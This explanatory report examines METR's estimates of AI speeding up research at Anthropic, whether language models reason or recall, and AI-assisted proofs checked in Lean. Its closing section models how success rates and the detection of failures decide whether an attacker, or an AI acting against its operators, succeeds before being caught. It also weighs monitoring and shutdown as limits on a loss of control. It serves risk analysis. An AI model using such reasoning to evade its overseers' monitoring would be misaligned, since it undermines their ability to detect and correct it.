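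In the pilot study in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of their own active time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. (Fine-tuning is extra training that adapts a finished model to a particular purpose.) Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast.

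This design avoids the main problems that spoiled METR's second trial. Nobody has to work without AI. Everyone does the same task, so participants can't withhold the tasks that suit AI best. METR counts each person's active hours, however many agents are running. However, the design can't show how much faster people are with AI than without it. If Opus 4.6 already sped people up on this task, the total speedup from Fable 5 is greater than 1.8.

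A 1.8-fold speed-up also doesn't mean a result 1.8 times as good. Suppose the people using Opus 4.6 halved the script's running time in eight hours. Those using Fable 5 might do the same in 4.4 hours, then find only small improvements in the time left because they would already have made the easy ones.

People can gain this much from agents that often fail when working alone, because someone who would have taken three hours to do a task may need only half an hour to correct a failed attempt. But METR's task suits AI unusually well, since anyone can check a faster script by running and timing it, while there is no such test for deciding which experiment to run next.

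### METR's investigation inside Anthropic

METR staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3 times.

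The estimate starts from Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's benchmark index. METR used it to compare how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Part of the evidence comes from models that Anthropic has not released. The Indian Express lists three, which finished training between July and October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 Anthropic published earlier because METR's includes these newer models. According to thezvi, someone looking only at the public models could still argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate.

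The result also depends on how METR analysed the scores. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other reasonable methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have understated their abilities, or Anthropic's models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. If the first is right, some of the apparent acceleration comes from scores catching up with the models' real abilities.

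METR was confident that the acceleration was not explained by Anthropic increasing its training compute (the computing power it uses to train models) faster than before. Interviews and staff surveys were consistent with AI having doubled the pace of progress. METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Taken literally, the 80% estimate means that if the pace doubled, progress without AI would have been about 1.2 times its old pace.

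The evidence that AI caused the acceleration is much weaker than the evidence that the acceleration happened. METR could not observe Anthropic working without AI over the same period, so it had to rule out other causes and rely partly on employees' reports. Employees also told METR that most of the gain came from AI assisting people, and little from AI doing research on its own. Such a gain is plausible even though agents often fail at research tasks when working alone, because people who supervise an unreliable assistant can still work much faster.

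Outsiders can't check much of this. METR sent Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including the analysis of what might slow progress down. Anthropic could not stop METR from publishing its overall conclusions or from disclosing which of them depended on the removed evidence. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal, and that much of the removed evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

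In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster.

Anthropic described the gain from AI more cautiously in public than in private. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the company's public report in August described a considerable gain, but less than a doubling. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below twofold and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far too small to measure, so "about twofold" would have been more informative than "less than twofold".

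### What a twelvefold gain would mean

Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures. In informal Slack polls, those using the company's most capable internal model estimated that it made them, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into them and because a gain for one person is not the same as a gain for the company. METR (2026) had earlier raised similar objections to an Anthropic staff survey from February. It criticised the small sample, the coarse answer options and the way the company framed the questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

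Taken literally, the claim of a 12-fold productivity gain means that someone does what used to be a 40-hour week's work, including meetings, reading and deciding what to try next, in three hours and 20 minutes. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* applies the same reasoning to an earlier claim of a fourfold gain. If that claim were true, Anthropic would be equally happy to give up AI and have every technical employee do four hours' work in each hour. Redwood thought even a fourfold gain in this sense was very unlikely.

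Employees may have been thinking only of the tasks they give to AI. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) distinguished how much faster AI makes a task from how valuable the result is to the person, the team or its leaders. For example, a researcher might use AI to make a chart in ten minutes that would once have taken two hours. That is twelve times as fast, but the chart adds very little value if nobody would have made it by hand.

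OpenAI asked its researchers how much they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. If a team with agents and 60% of its people does as much as the full team without agents, the agents multiply each person's output by about 1.7 (1 ÷ 0.6). Although the questions are still hypothetical, and a team that gave up its best agents might fall back on older ones, respondents had to weigh AI against resources they would miss.

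### From faster coding to faster research

Writing code faster does not by itself increase a company's output. If ten programmers submit twice as many changes but their reviewers can't read any more than before, the company merges the same amount of code and the queue of unreviewed changes grows.

Kwa has tried to estimate how much of a gain in coding reaches the research. By Anthropic's count, its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. Anthropic itself calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Kwa's calculation, with which some of his colleagues at METR disagree, uses a standard formula from economics:

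researcher output = Mᵝ

M is the factor by which the amount of code increases, and β is the share of working time that researchers spent on coding before AI. The formula assumes that extra code is worth less and less while the rest of a researcher's work stays the same. If β is one half, eight times as much code gives √8, or about 2.8, times as much output.

AI research also needs computing power for experiments, which faster coding doesn't supply. Kwa therefore uses a second formula, from Ryan Greenblatt, in which overall speed rises with researcher output to the power of 0.55 when computing power stays the same. The last column below adjusts for AI code being longer than human code that does the same job, using a rough factor of 1.83 from METR's 2025 trial.

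| Quantity | Using Anthropic's count | Allowing for longer code |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per person | 8 times | 4.4 times |
| Output per researcher | 2.8 times | 2.1 times |
| Overall speed of research and development | 1.8 times | 1.5 times |

An eightfold gain and a 1.5-fold gain can therefore both be correct for the same company in the same months. The calculation leaves out AI's help with work other than coding. If AI made that work 1.3 times as fast, the gain in output per researcher in the middle column would rise from 2.8-fold to 3.2-fold.

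By the same formula, the overall speed of research would double if each researcher produced about 3.5 times as much, and nearly quadruple if each produced twelve times as much. METR's estimate of a doubling therefore supports a large gain for individuals, but well short of twelvefold.

Researchers' productivity and the pace of AI progress can change separately. A company can improve its models faster by buying more chips, without anyone becoming more productive. Its researchers can also run ten times as many experiments and learn little more if good ideas are scarce. METR's estimate of a doubling comes closest to measuring progress directly, but it is based on tasks with clear answers, so it may overstate the gain on work that is harder to check. It may also be too high because Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 was unusually slow. METR thinks it could also be too low, since some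 growth rates had risen again just before the investigation ended.

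## Do language models reason about technical problems or recall solutions?

Language models do both. They can reproduce fixes and answers from their training data, and in 2026 they also solved famous, previously unsolved mathematical problems. The best-known experiments behind the claim that models only match patterns found real weaknesses, but they tested models from 2024 and 2025, and flaws in the tests explain some of the failures. Reliability depends at least as much on error checking, because even a model that is usually wrong can produce dependable results if something rejects its mistakes.

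### Changing the details of school problems

Changing the details of a problem should make a model fail if it has memorised the problem, but barely affect its performance if it understands the method. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) tested this in *GSM-Symbolic* using GSM8K, a popular benchmark of school arithmetic. They turned 100 of its questions into templates with blanks for the names and numbers, then filled in each template 50 times to make 50 versions of the same test, which they gave to 25 models.

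They also made some questions longer. One is to calculate the price of a 60-minute phone call that costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that. A harder version adds a third rate after 25 minutes, and the hardest adds a discount for large bills. In a final version, they added a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. The table shows the percentage of questions that each of four models answered correctly.

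| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | One extra clause | Two extra clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B (instruction-tuned) | 87.0 | 79.1 | 68.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 94.3 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Changing the numbers lowered most models' scores more than changing the names did, which could mean that the original questions had leaked into their training data. But the drops were small for the strongest models, and researchers dispute whether the drops are statistically significant. Mirzadeh and colleagues treated each model's score on the original 100 questions as exact. They acknowledge that the drops would not be significant under the test other researchers have recommended, which allows for uncertainty in both scores.

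The extra clauses sharply lowered the weaker models' scores but barely affected o1-preview's. A lower score on longer questions is also weak evidence against reasoning, because anyone who reasons but sometimes makes mistakes will make more of them when there are more steps.

The irrelevant clauses exposed a clearer fault. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Showing a model eight worked versions of the same question, without the irrelevant clause, often made no difference.

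Some of the other questions are more ambiguous. One asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each, and a careful reader might wonder whether to leave out the donated ones. School problems also rarely include irrelevant facts, so models may have learned to use every number, which is a kind of pattern matching but is different from remembering the answer.

Familiarity has a similar but limited effect on real code. When Chen, Yang and colleagues disguised well-known projects, agents' scores fell by 6 to 14 points on old tasks but not on new ones.

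### Puzzles of increasing size

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), the Apple study that Marcus cites, used four puzzles because researchers can make them harder without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs to another peg, one disc at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. With n discs this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five discs, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. In River Crossing, pairs of people have to cross a river in a small boat under rules about who may be together. The other two involve swapping checkers and restacking blocks.

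The models, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, had to write out every move without using tools, and a simulator checked the moves. Accuracy fell to almost zero when the puzzles exceeded a certain size, which was around eight discs for the Tower of Hanoi. As the puzzles approached that size, the models wrote less reasoning, although they were well below their output limit. They did no better when the prompt included the algorithm for solving the puzzle.

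In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) objected that some of the tests were unfair. River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people, but the researchers counted those cases as failures. Long Tower of Hanoi solutions could also exceed the models' output limits. At about ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens is enough for 12 discs but not 13. When Lawsen asked for a program that prints the solution for 15 discs, several models nearly always wrote a correct one, though Lawsen ran too few trials to measure the success rate precisely.

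Shojaee and colleagues then dropped the impossible crossings and the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 discs, and their main result held. A solution for eight discs needs only about 2,550 tokens, and the models typically first went wrong around move 40. They also failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11 moves. Lawsen suggests that models cut their answers short because they misjudge how much room they have, but this would not explain a wrong move so early in the answer.

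A model's success rate can collapse suddenly as a puzzle gets larger, even if its reasoning doesn't break down at a certain size. If a model gets each move right 99% of the time, it will solve the Tower of Hanoi 73% of the time with five discs (0.99³¹), 8% of the time with eight, and almost never with ten. But a constant error rate can't fully explain the collapse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten discs but failed before the 50th move with 12.

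The same model was nearly perfect on the 31-move Tower of Hanoi but failed the 11-move River Crossing. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the model had seen few examples of larger River Crossing puzzles because they are rare on the web. This contrast is some of their best evidence that models depend on familiar material.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time to rule out answer length as the obstacle, but the model still began to fail at around eight discs. The length of a solution was a poor guide to a puzzle's difficulty. The model reliably solved River Crossing with 100 pairs and a boat for four, but had most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where far fewer sequences of moves work.

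The weakness persisted in some later models. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) covers nine puzzles, with models including GPT-5 Pro, and describes a sharp collapse in performance on the Tower of Hanoi as errors compound.

How much this matters for programming depends on whether the model is allowed to write a program. Shojaee and colleagues argue that tools would undermine the test, because the algorithm is well known and a model could reproduce it without understanding the puzzle. That is a fair reason to forbid tools when studying reasoning. But a coding agent that can't list 32,767 moves directly can still write and run a short program that lists them correctly, which is all its users need.

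### New problems from programming contests

In a programming contest, competitors must invent a method and turn it into code that passes hidden tests within a time limit. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) collects 584 contest problems, each captured before solutions appeared online. Its ratings work like chess ratings, so a contestant rated 2000 has an even chance of solving a problem rated 2000. It classes problems rated above 3000 as hard.

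The best model, o4-mini-high, solved 83.1% of the easy problems, 53.5% of the medium ones and none of the hard ones. No other model solved a hard problem either. But the model's own rating was 2116, which put it in the top 1.5% of human contestants. The standard formula for such ratings is:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + 10^((problem's rating − contestant's rating) / 400))

A person rated 2116 has about a 0.6% chance of solving a problem rated 3000, and less for anything harder. Nearly all human contestants would therefore have scored close to zero too.

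In mid-2025, models were much better at applying known methods than at finding new ones. They did well on problems they could solve by combining standard techniques, which appear many times in their training data, and worse on problems that required a fresh insight or the handling of many special cases. Zheng and colleagues also compared 125 failed programs by o3-mini with 125 by people of similar rating. The model was relatively good at writing the code, but its approach was wrong more often than people's were. Models' programs often failed even the examples printed in the problem.

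Scores have risen a great deal since. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) reports that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 solved 83.8% of LiveCodeBench Pro with one attempt per problem. It gives only an overall score, so it is unclear how many hard problems the model solved.

Their own system provides better evidence, because it worked on problems that were not yet public. They ran it unofficially on the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics, the leading programming contest for school students, with the same limits on time, internet access and submissions as the contestants. It scored 535.4 out of 600, while the best human scored 498.27. The system can't have memorised the solutions, though it may have already learned all the techniques it needed.

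Models still struggle with harder versions of familiar problems. *BenchEvolver* (2026) describes a method for rewriting contest problems that models already solve. On a set of 91 problems that mixes the rewritten ones with hard originals, GPT-5.5 solved 62.6% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 27.5%. Because the rewriting makes the problems harder as well as less familiar, these scores can't show how much the models relied on memory.

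### Solutions that did not exist to be recalled

Open problems in mathematics distinguish reasoning from recall more clearly, because their solutions can't have been in the training data. Models solved several important ones in 2026, with varying amounts of human help.

**The unit distance conjecture.** In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly the same distance apart, and conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than n. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved this by constructing an infinite family of arrangements with many more such pairs. It did so during routine testing, according to The Algorithmic Bridge. Quanta Magazine reports that the model used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics, and that human mathematicians substantially improved on its result within weeks. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest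 math breakthrough yet* quotes the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who wrote that no earlier AI proof had come close to the standard of a top journal.

*A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on Terence Tao's blog What's new, explains the conjecture. A polynomial map turns one list of numbers into another by adding and multiplying. Its Jacobian determinant shows whether the map can be reversed near a given point. The conjecture was that if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map reverses the whole map.

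In July, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a counterexample in three variables, found with Claude Fable. The mathematician John Baez posted a check that anyone can repeat. The determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends three different points to (−1/4, 0, 0), so it has no inverse. One of those points is (1, −3/2, 13/2). The third coordinate of the output is 2x − x³z − 3x²y, which at that point is 2 − 6.5 + 4.5 = 0, as required.

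In *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026), Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz confirmed the result with Isabelle, a program that checks proofs. They note that the question came from another mathematician, Akhil Mathew.

In October OpenAI released an AI proof of the **Unique Games Conjecture**, which Subhash Khot had posed in 2002. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximate methods is NP-hard, which means that no fast method can do it unless a very large class of hard problems also has one. In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), Scott Aaronson reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. People supplied the question and years of earlier research.

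The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859, states that all the zeros of the zeta function, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. The function is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge and Claude proved the hypothesis in November after about six weeks of work.

Alpöge chose the directions and started from a 1969 proof by Sergei Stepanov of a similar statement in a simpler setting. Stepanov's proof relies on a calculus technique that does not work for whole numbers, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge replaced the technique with a chain of mathematical transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. He wrote that Claude "far outpaced me" near the end, and he does not yet understand every part of the proof.

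These results refute the claim that models can only return existing solutions. The broader claim that they only recombine familiar patterns is harder to refute, since Claude's extension of Stepanov's method and the OpenAI model's use of ideas from another field could both count as recombination. But mathematicians also build proofs from known methods. If pattern matching can prove the Riemann hypothesis, we can't infer much about a system's limits from calling it a pattern matcher.

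The results are much weaker evidence of reliability. After OpenAI announced solutions to ten open problems in August, its researcher Noam Brown said the company had tried other major problems without success (quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*). Anthropic describes an earlier attempt by Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which produced only a related result. Published solutions show that a system can sometimes solve such problems, but its success rate could still be very low.

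### How a strict check turns errors into dependable results

In July 2026, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard told Fortune (2026) that AI could not yet create a delicate 150-page proof, because models tend to bridge gaps with plausible filler. By November, Claude had helped produce a proof whose machine-written draft ran to more than 250,000 pages. Claude may still write filler, but the proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

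A Lean file states a theorem and then gives a proof. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the rules of logic and from results already proved. For example, to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, a model can write the numbers as 2a and 2b and their sum as 2(a + b). If it writes the sum as 2ab instead, Lean rejects the step, however convincing the explanation around it. The model can then read the error message and try again.

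This way of working is called generate and check. Suppose each attempt is right with probability p, and the checker accepts every right answer but also accepts a wrong one with probability f. Then:

share of accepted answers that are right = p / (p + (1 − p)f)

| Chance an attempt is right | No wrong answers accepted | 1 in 1,000 accepted | 1 in 100 accepted | 1 in 10 accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
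| 50% | 100% | 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.9% |
| 1% | 100% | 91.0% | 50.3% | 9.2% |
| 0.01% | 100% | 9.1% | 1.0% | 0.1% |

A perfect checker accepts only right answers, even if the model fails 9,999 times out of 10,000. If the checker sometimes accepts wrong answers, the accepted answers become less reliable as problems get harder. For example, a test suite that passes one in every 100 wrong programs is good enough for a model that is right half the time. But on a problem where the model is right only 1% of the time, about half the programs that pass will be wrong.

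Checking each step helps far more than checking only the finished work. If a proof has 1,000 steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, its chance of getting the whole proof right in one go is about one in 10⁴⁶. If a checker examines every step and the model retries the failures, the model needs about 1,100 attempts at single steps to finish. This assumes that the overall plan is sound and that each retry has the same chance of success. Arguments that errors compound, like the one Marcus makes, are therefore much weaker when a computer can check each step as the model works.

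Contest programmers get a looser form of this feedback from the judge's scores. Ficek and colleagues built a system that generates up to 200 programs for a problem, submits ten that differ from one another, and uses the scores to guide the next round. On the 2025 olympiad, where a gold medal required 438.3 points, one of their models averaged 304 with a single attempt and 502 after five rounds.

A checker can't help if the model never generates a right answer, and trying many answers can be expensive. In September, OpenAI used 10,000 agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, according to Quanta Magazine, and ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* puts the reported cost at $15 million. Checking costs much less. Two independent checkers accepted the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one in about three minutes and the other in about 28, according to HeadTopics'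 *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*.

Some mathematicians now wait for software such as Lean to check their proofs before they publish. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) reports that in September Tristan Buckmaster released three results about fluid equations with proofs verified in Lean, but held back a fourth because Lean had not finished checking it.

### Where the check is missing or tests the wrong thing

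Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the statement in the file, but people have to decide whether that statement is the one they care about. For example, the Riemann hypothesis excludes the zeta function's zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, so a formal version that did not exclude them would be false. A version that excluded every zero by mistake would be true but useless, and Lean would accept a one-line proof of it.

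People had already written a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, so Claude did not have to write its own. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes the project that added the statement to Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Andrew Sutherland of MIT confirmed that the proof is of Mathlib's version and uses only three standard axioms, which ruled out a hidden assumption that the hypothesis is true.

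Checkers can have bugs too, so the reviewers used several independent ones, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Two of these checkers have been formally proven never to accept an incorrect proof. The reviewers also worked from an exported copy, so that malicious code in the original files could not affect the result. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors.

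Few programs have a specification as settled as the statement of the Riemann hypothesis. A programmer could prove in Lean that a login page always rejects an empty password, and the page might still admit someone who sends no password at all. The proof would be correct, but the programmer would have left out a requirement. Many failures in coding benchmarks and security tests also involve missing requirements, and a stricter checker would not catch them unless someone first wrote down what the program must and must not do.

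Other questions, such as whether a design will be easy to maintain, have no quick test. Models can get even simple facts wrong when their answers aren't checked. Days after Alpöge announced the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, Cook asked Claude whether most mathematicians had believed the conjecture before the counterexample appeared. Claude replied that there was no counterexample and that the problem was still open (Cook, 2026, *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*).

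Claude was probably repeating what had been true when its training data was collected, so this was a failure of recall. A web search would have corrected it. Anthropic's models could help overturn a decades-old conjecture and, in the same week, wrongly deny that anyone had done so. Anyone could check the counterexample by repeating the calculation that came with it, but Claude gave Cook nothing to test its answer against.

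## Does unreliability make AI systems less dangerous?

Unreliability makes an AI system less dangerous when a failed attempt is costly or a success is hard to recognise. It gives much less protection when someone can try many times at little risk and easily see which attempt worked. The usual argument for not worrying about near-term systems ignores this difference:

1. Serious technical harm requires long, dependable technical work.
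2. Current AI systems cannot do such work.
3. Near-term AI systems therefore pose little threat of serious technical harm.

But some kinds of harm don't require long, reliable work, and current systems sometimes complete long tasks, though not reliably.

### The written versions of the argument

*AI's Reliability Gap*, an essay from mid-2026, argues that AI systems too unreliable to replace office workers will not manage the thousands or millions of "high-precision, high-stakes executions" that taking over the world would require. It says analysts have measured what AI can do at its best and neglected how consistently it does it. On a benchmark of customer service for a bank, GPT-5.5 completed about 37% of tasks in a single attempt, but only about 21% in all four of four attempts. On a benchmark of tax work, GPT-5.5 Pro scored about 78% with one attempt and about 29% when it had to be right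 five times out of five. The 29% may be a calculation and not a measurement, because it matches the formula for independent attempts (0.78⁵).

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, found no immediate risk of "loss of control", in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. This was partly because agents failed on longer tasks, lost track of their progress and often could not adapt to unexpected obstacles. But the report also noted that the length of task agents could handle was growing quickly. It discusses cyberattacks separately.

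Both works are most convincing about the most extreme outcomes. Taking over the world would presumably require many steps to go right, including some that couldn't be retried, while a criminal trying to break into one company needs to succeed only once.

The essay's explanation for AI's uneven progress also weakens the case for applying its conclusion to hacking. It says the main recent training methods work well in mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answer, and poorly in most office work. Much of hacking also has a clear result, so AI may be considerably better at it than at the banking and tax work the essay cites.

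A reader commented on the essay that people are unreliable too, and that software companies cope by having employees test and review each other's work. The reader suggested that AI systems could fill all those roles. This would help only with mistakes that the reviewing systems can recognise, and agents have trouble finding the first mistake even in another agent's work.

### Unable to do it, or unable to do it every time

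AI can't do long projects dependably, if that means succeeding every time. On the long projects in Multi-step SWE, Claude Opus 5.5 failed far too often for a company that needs every project to work, but it completed nearly a third of them at least once. That may be enough for someone who needs only one success.

OpenAI's assessment of its Astra model shows how much the two meanings can differ. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) sets out the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety rules. A model reaches this level if, without human intervention, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical systems. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra*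 that Astra met the threshold when given the right tools and access, which no earlier OpenAI model had done.

This is OpenAI's judgement of its own model, but the company had little to gain from exaggerating, because the designation requires stronger safeguards. The released model, GPT-6 Astra, completed only 6.9% of its attempts on Multi-step SWE. The definition of Critical doesn't specify a success rate, so a model can meet it while failing most of the time.

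The argument also assumes that near-term systems will be about as unreliable as current ones. The evidence is mixed. The length of tasks that AI systems can complete half the time has been doubling every few months, but inside OpenAI the length they could complete 80% of the time barely rose between March and October.

### How repeated attempts change the odds

Suppose someone has a large ring of keys, and each key has a 5% chance of opening a lock. They can keep trying keys on a padlock at home until one works, but they may get only one or two tries at a guarded door. They are therefore far more likely to succeed at home, even though the keys are equally unreliable in both places.

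Whether unreliability makes an AI system less dangerous for a given task depends on how easily someone can tell that an attempt has worked, whether they can try again, and how much a failure would hurt them. If the main risk of failing is getting caught, a short formula shows how these factors combine.

Let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds and d the chance that a failed attempt is detected, which ends the effort. An undetected failure has probability (1 − p)(1 − d) and leaves the person where they started. If P is the chance of succeeding before being detected, then:

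P = p + (1 − p)(1 − d)P

Solving for P gives:

P = p / (p + (1 − p)d)

| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 1% of failures detected | 10% detected | 50% detected | All detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 91% | 67% | 50% |
| 5% | 84% | 34% | 9.5% | 5% |
| 1% | 50% | 9% | 2% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 9% | 1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

The danger from an unreliable system therefore depends on how often its failures are detected as well as how often it succeeds. A system that fails 19 times out of 20 has about an 84% chance of succeeding before it is caught if 1% of its failures are detected, but will probably be caught first if half of them are. To have the same 84% chance despite the better detection, it would need to succeed in about 72% of its attempts.

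The formula allows unlimited attempts. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, gives a more general version for a process that can end in several ways, including one for a limited number of attempts, K. In the notation used here:

chance within K attempts = (p / h) × (1 − (1 − h)ᴷ), where h = p + (1 − p)d

With p at 5% and d at 1%, the chance of success is 39% within ten attempts and just under 10% within two. A limit on attempts can therefore protect a system even when its owners rarely detect failures.

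Detection also has to stop the attempts, because, as Bouke points out, a monitor that only observes doesn't change the chance of success. Stopping one attacker may not be enough. If ten attackers work independently and each has a 9.5% chance of success, there is a 63% chance that at least one succeeds.

Repeated attempts don't help on a task that a model can never solve, and an average success rate doesn't show how many such tasks there are. A 5% average could mean that a model has a 5% chance on every task, or a 50% chance on a tenth of tasks and no chance on the rest. If 1% of failures are detected, repeated attempts would eventually succeed on 84% of tasks in the first case but only 10% in the second.

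The chance of success can also change between attempts. An attacker may learn from a failure and do better next time, or the failure may alert defenders.

Finally, the formula assumes that people recognise a success when they get one. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), researchers generated 10,000 answers to each of a set of mathematics problems. For many problems the right answer appeared, but so rarely that choosing the most common answer missed it. Repeated attempts also help less when the checker makes mistakes. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) found that when accepting a wrong answer carried a penalty, the best number of attempts was often below ten, though the models tested are now old.

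### Which threats tolerate errors

The same model can therefore be too unreliable for one harmful purpose and reliable enough for another.

| Activity | Is success easy to check? | Can failures be repeated? | Main cost of a failure | Protection from unreliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws in software | Usually | Yes, in private | Computing time | Little |
| Sustained intrusion into a defended network | Partly | Until defenders respond | Discovery and loss of access | Substantial for a well-monitored target |
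| Speeding up AI research | Often for code, rarely for judgement | Yes, openly | Computing time and staff time | Some |
| An AI acting against its operators | Often not | Perhaps only a few times | Shutdown or retraining | The most, while monitoring works |

Errors matter least in **finding flaws in software**, because people can search a copy on their own computers, where the software's owner can't detect failed attempts. If a system finds a particular flaw in one attempt out of 1,000, it has about a 95% chance of finding it within 3,000 attempts. At $1 an attempt, that would cost $3,000.

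Defenders can run the same search and repair what they find, but they need to be more thorough than attackers. If a program has 20 serious flaws and the defenders' system has a 90% chance of finding each one, it will miss at least one 88% of the time. But the flaws it misses may be the hardest to find, so an attacker with the same system may miss them too.

In a sustained intrusion, the attacker has to complete several stages while defenders may be watching. Suppose there are five stages, each attempt at a stage has a 5% chance of success, and the attacker can keep retrying until detected. If defenders detect 1% of failures, the attacker completes all five stages about 42% of the time. If they detect 10%, the figure falls to about 0.5%. The argument that errors compound works well in this case because each mistake can end the whole effort.

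But an attacker with a 0.5% chance of getting into any one organisation would expect to get into about five if they attacked 1,000 similar and equally well-defended ones. Unreliability therefore protects better against an attacker with a particular target than against one who will accept any victim.

AI can **speed up AI research** even if it is unreliable, because researchers can discard bad results and don't need to hide failed experiments. METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic roughly doubled is consistent with this. Faster research could bring other dangerous abilities sooner and leave less time to prepare for them, though it is not harmful in itself.

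**An AI acting against its operators** would probably have the least room for error. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three conditions for a loss of control: the AI has the necessary abilities, it tends to use them harmfully, and people give it access and opportunity. A system that often makes visible mistakes would have trouble working against people who can inspect its records and shut it down.

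Clumsy attempts to cause harm would also serve as warnings. If many systems had harmful aims, the first to act would probably be one that overestimated its chances, so people would likely see incompetent attempts before competent ones. These warnings help only if people notice them, respond, and don't take the incompetence as proof that AI systems aren't dangerous.

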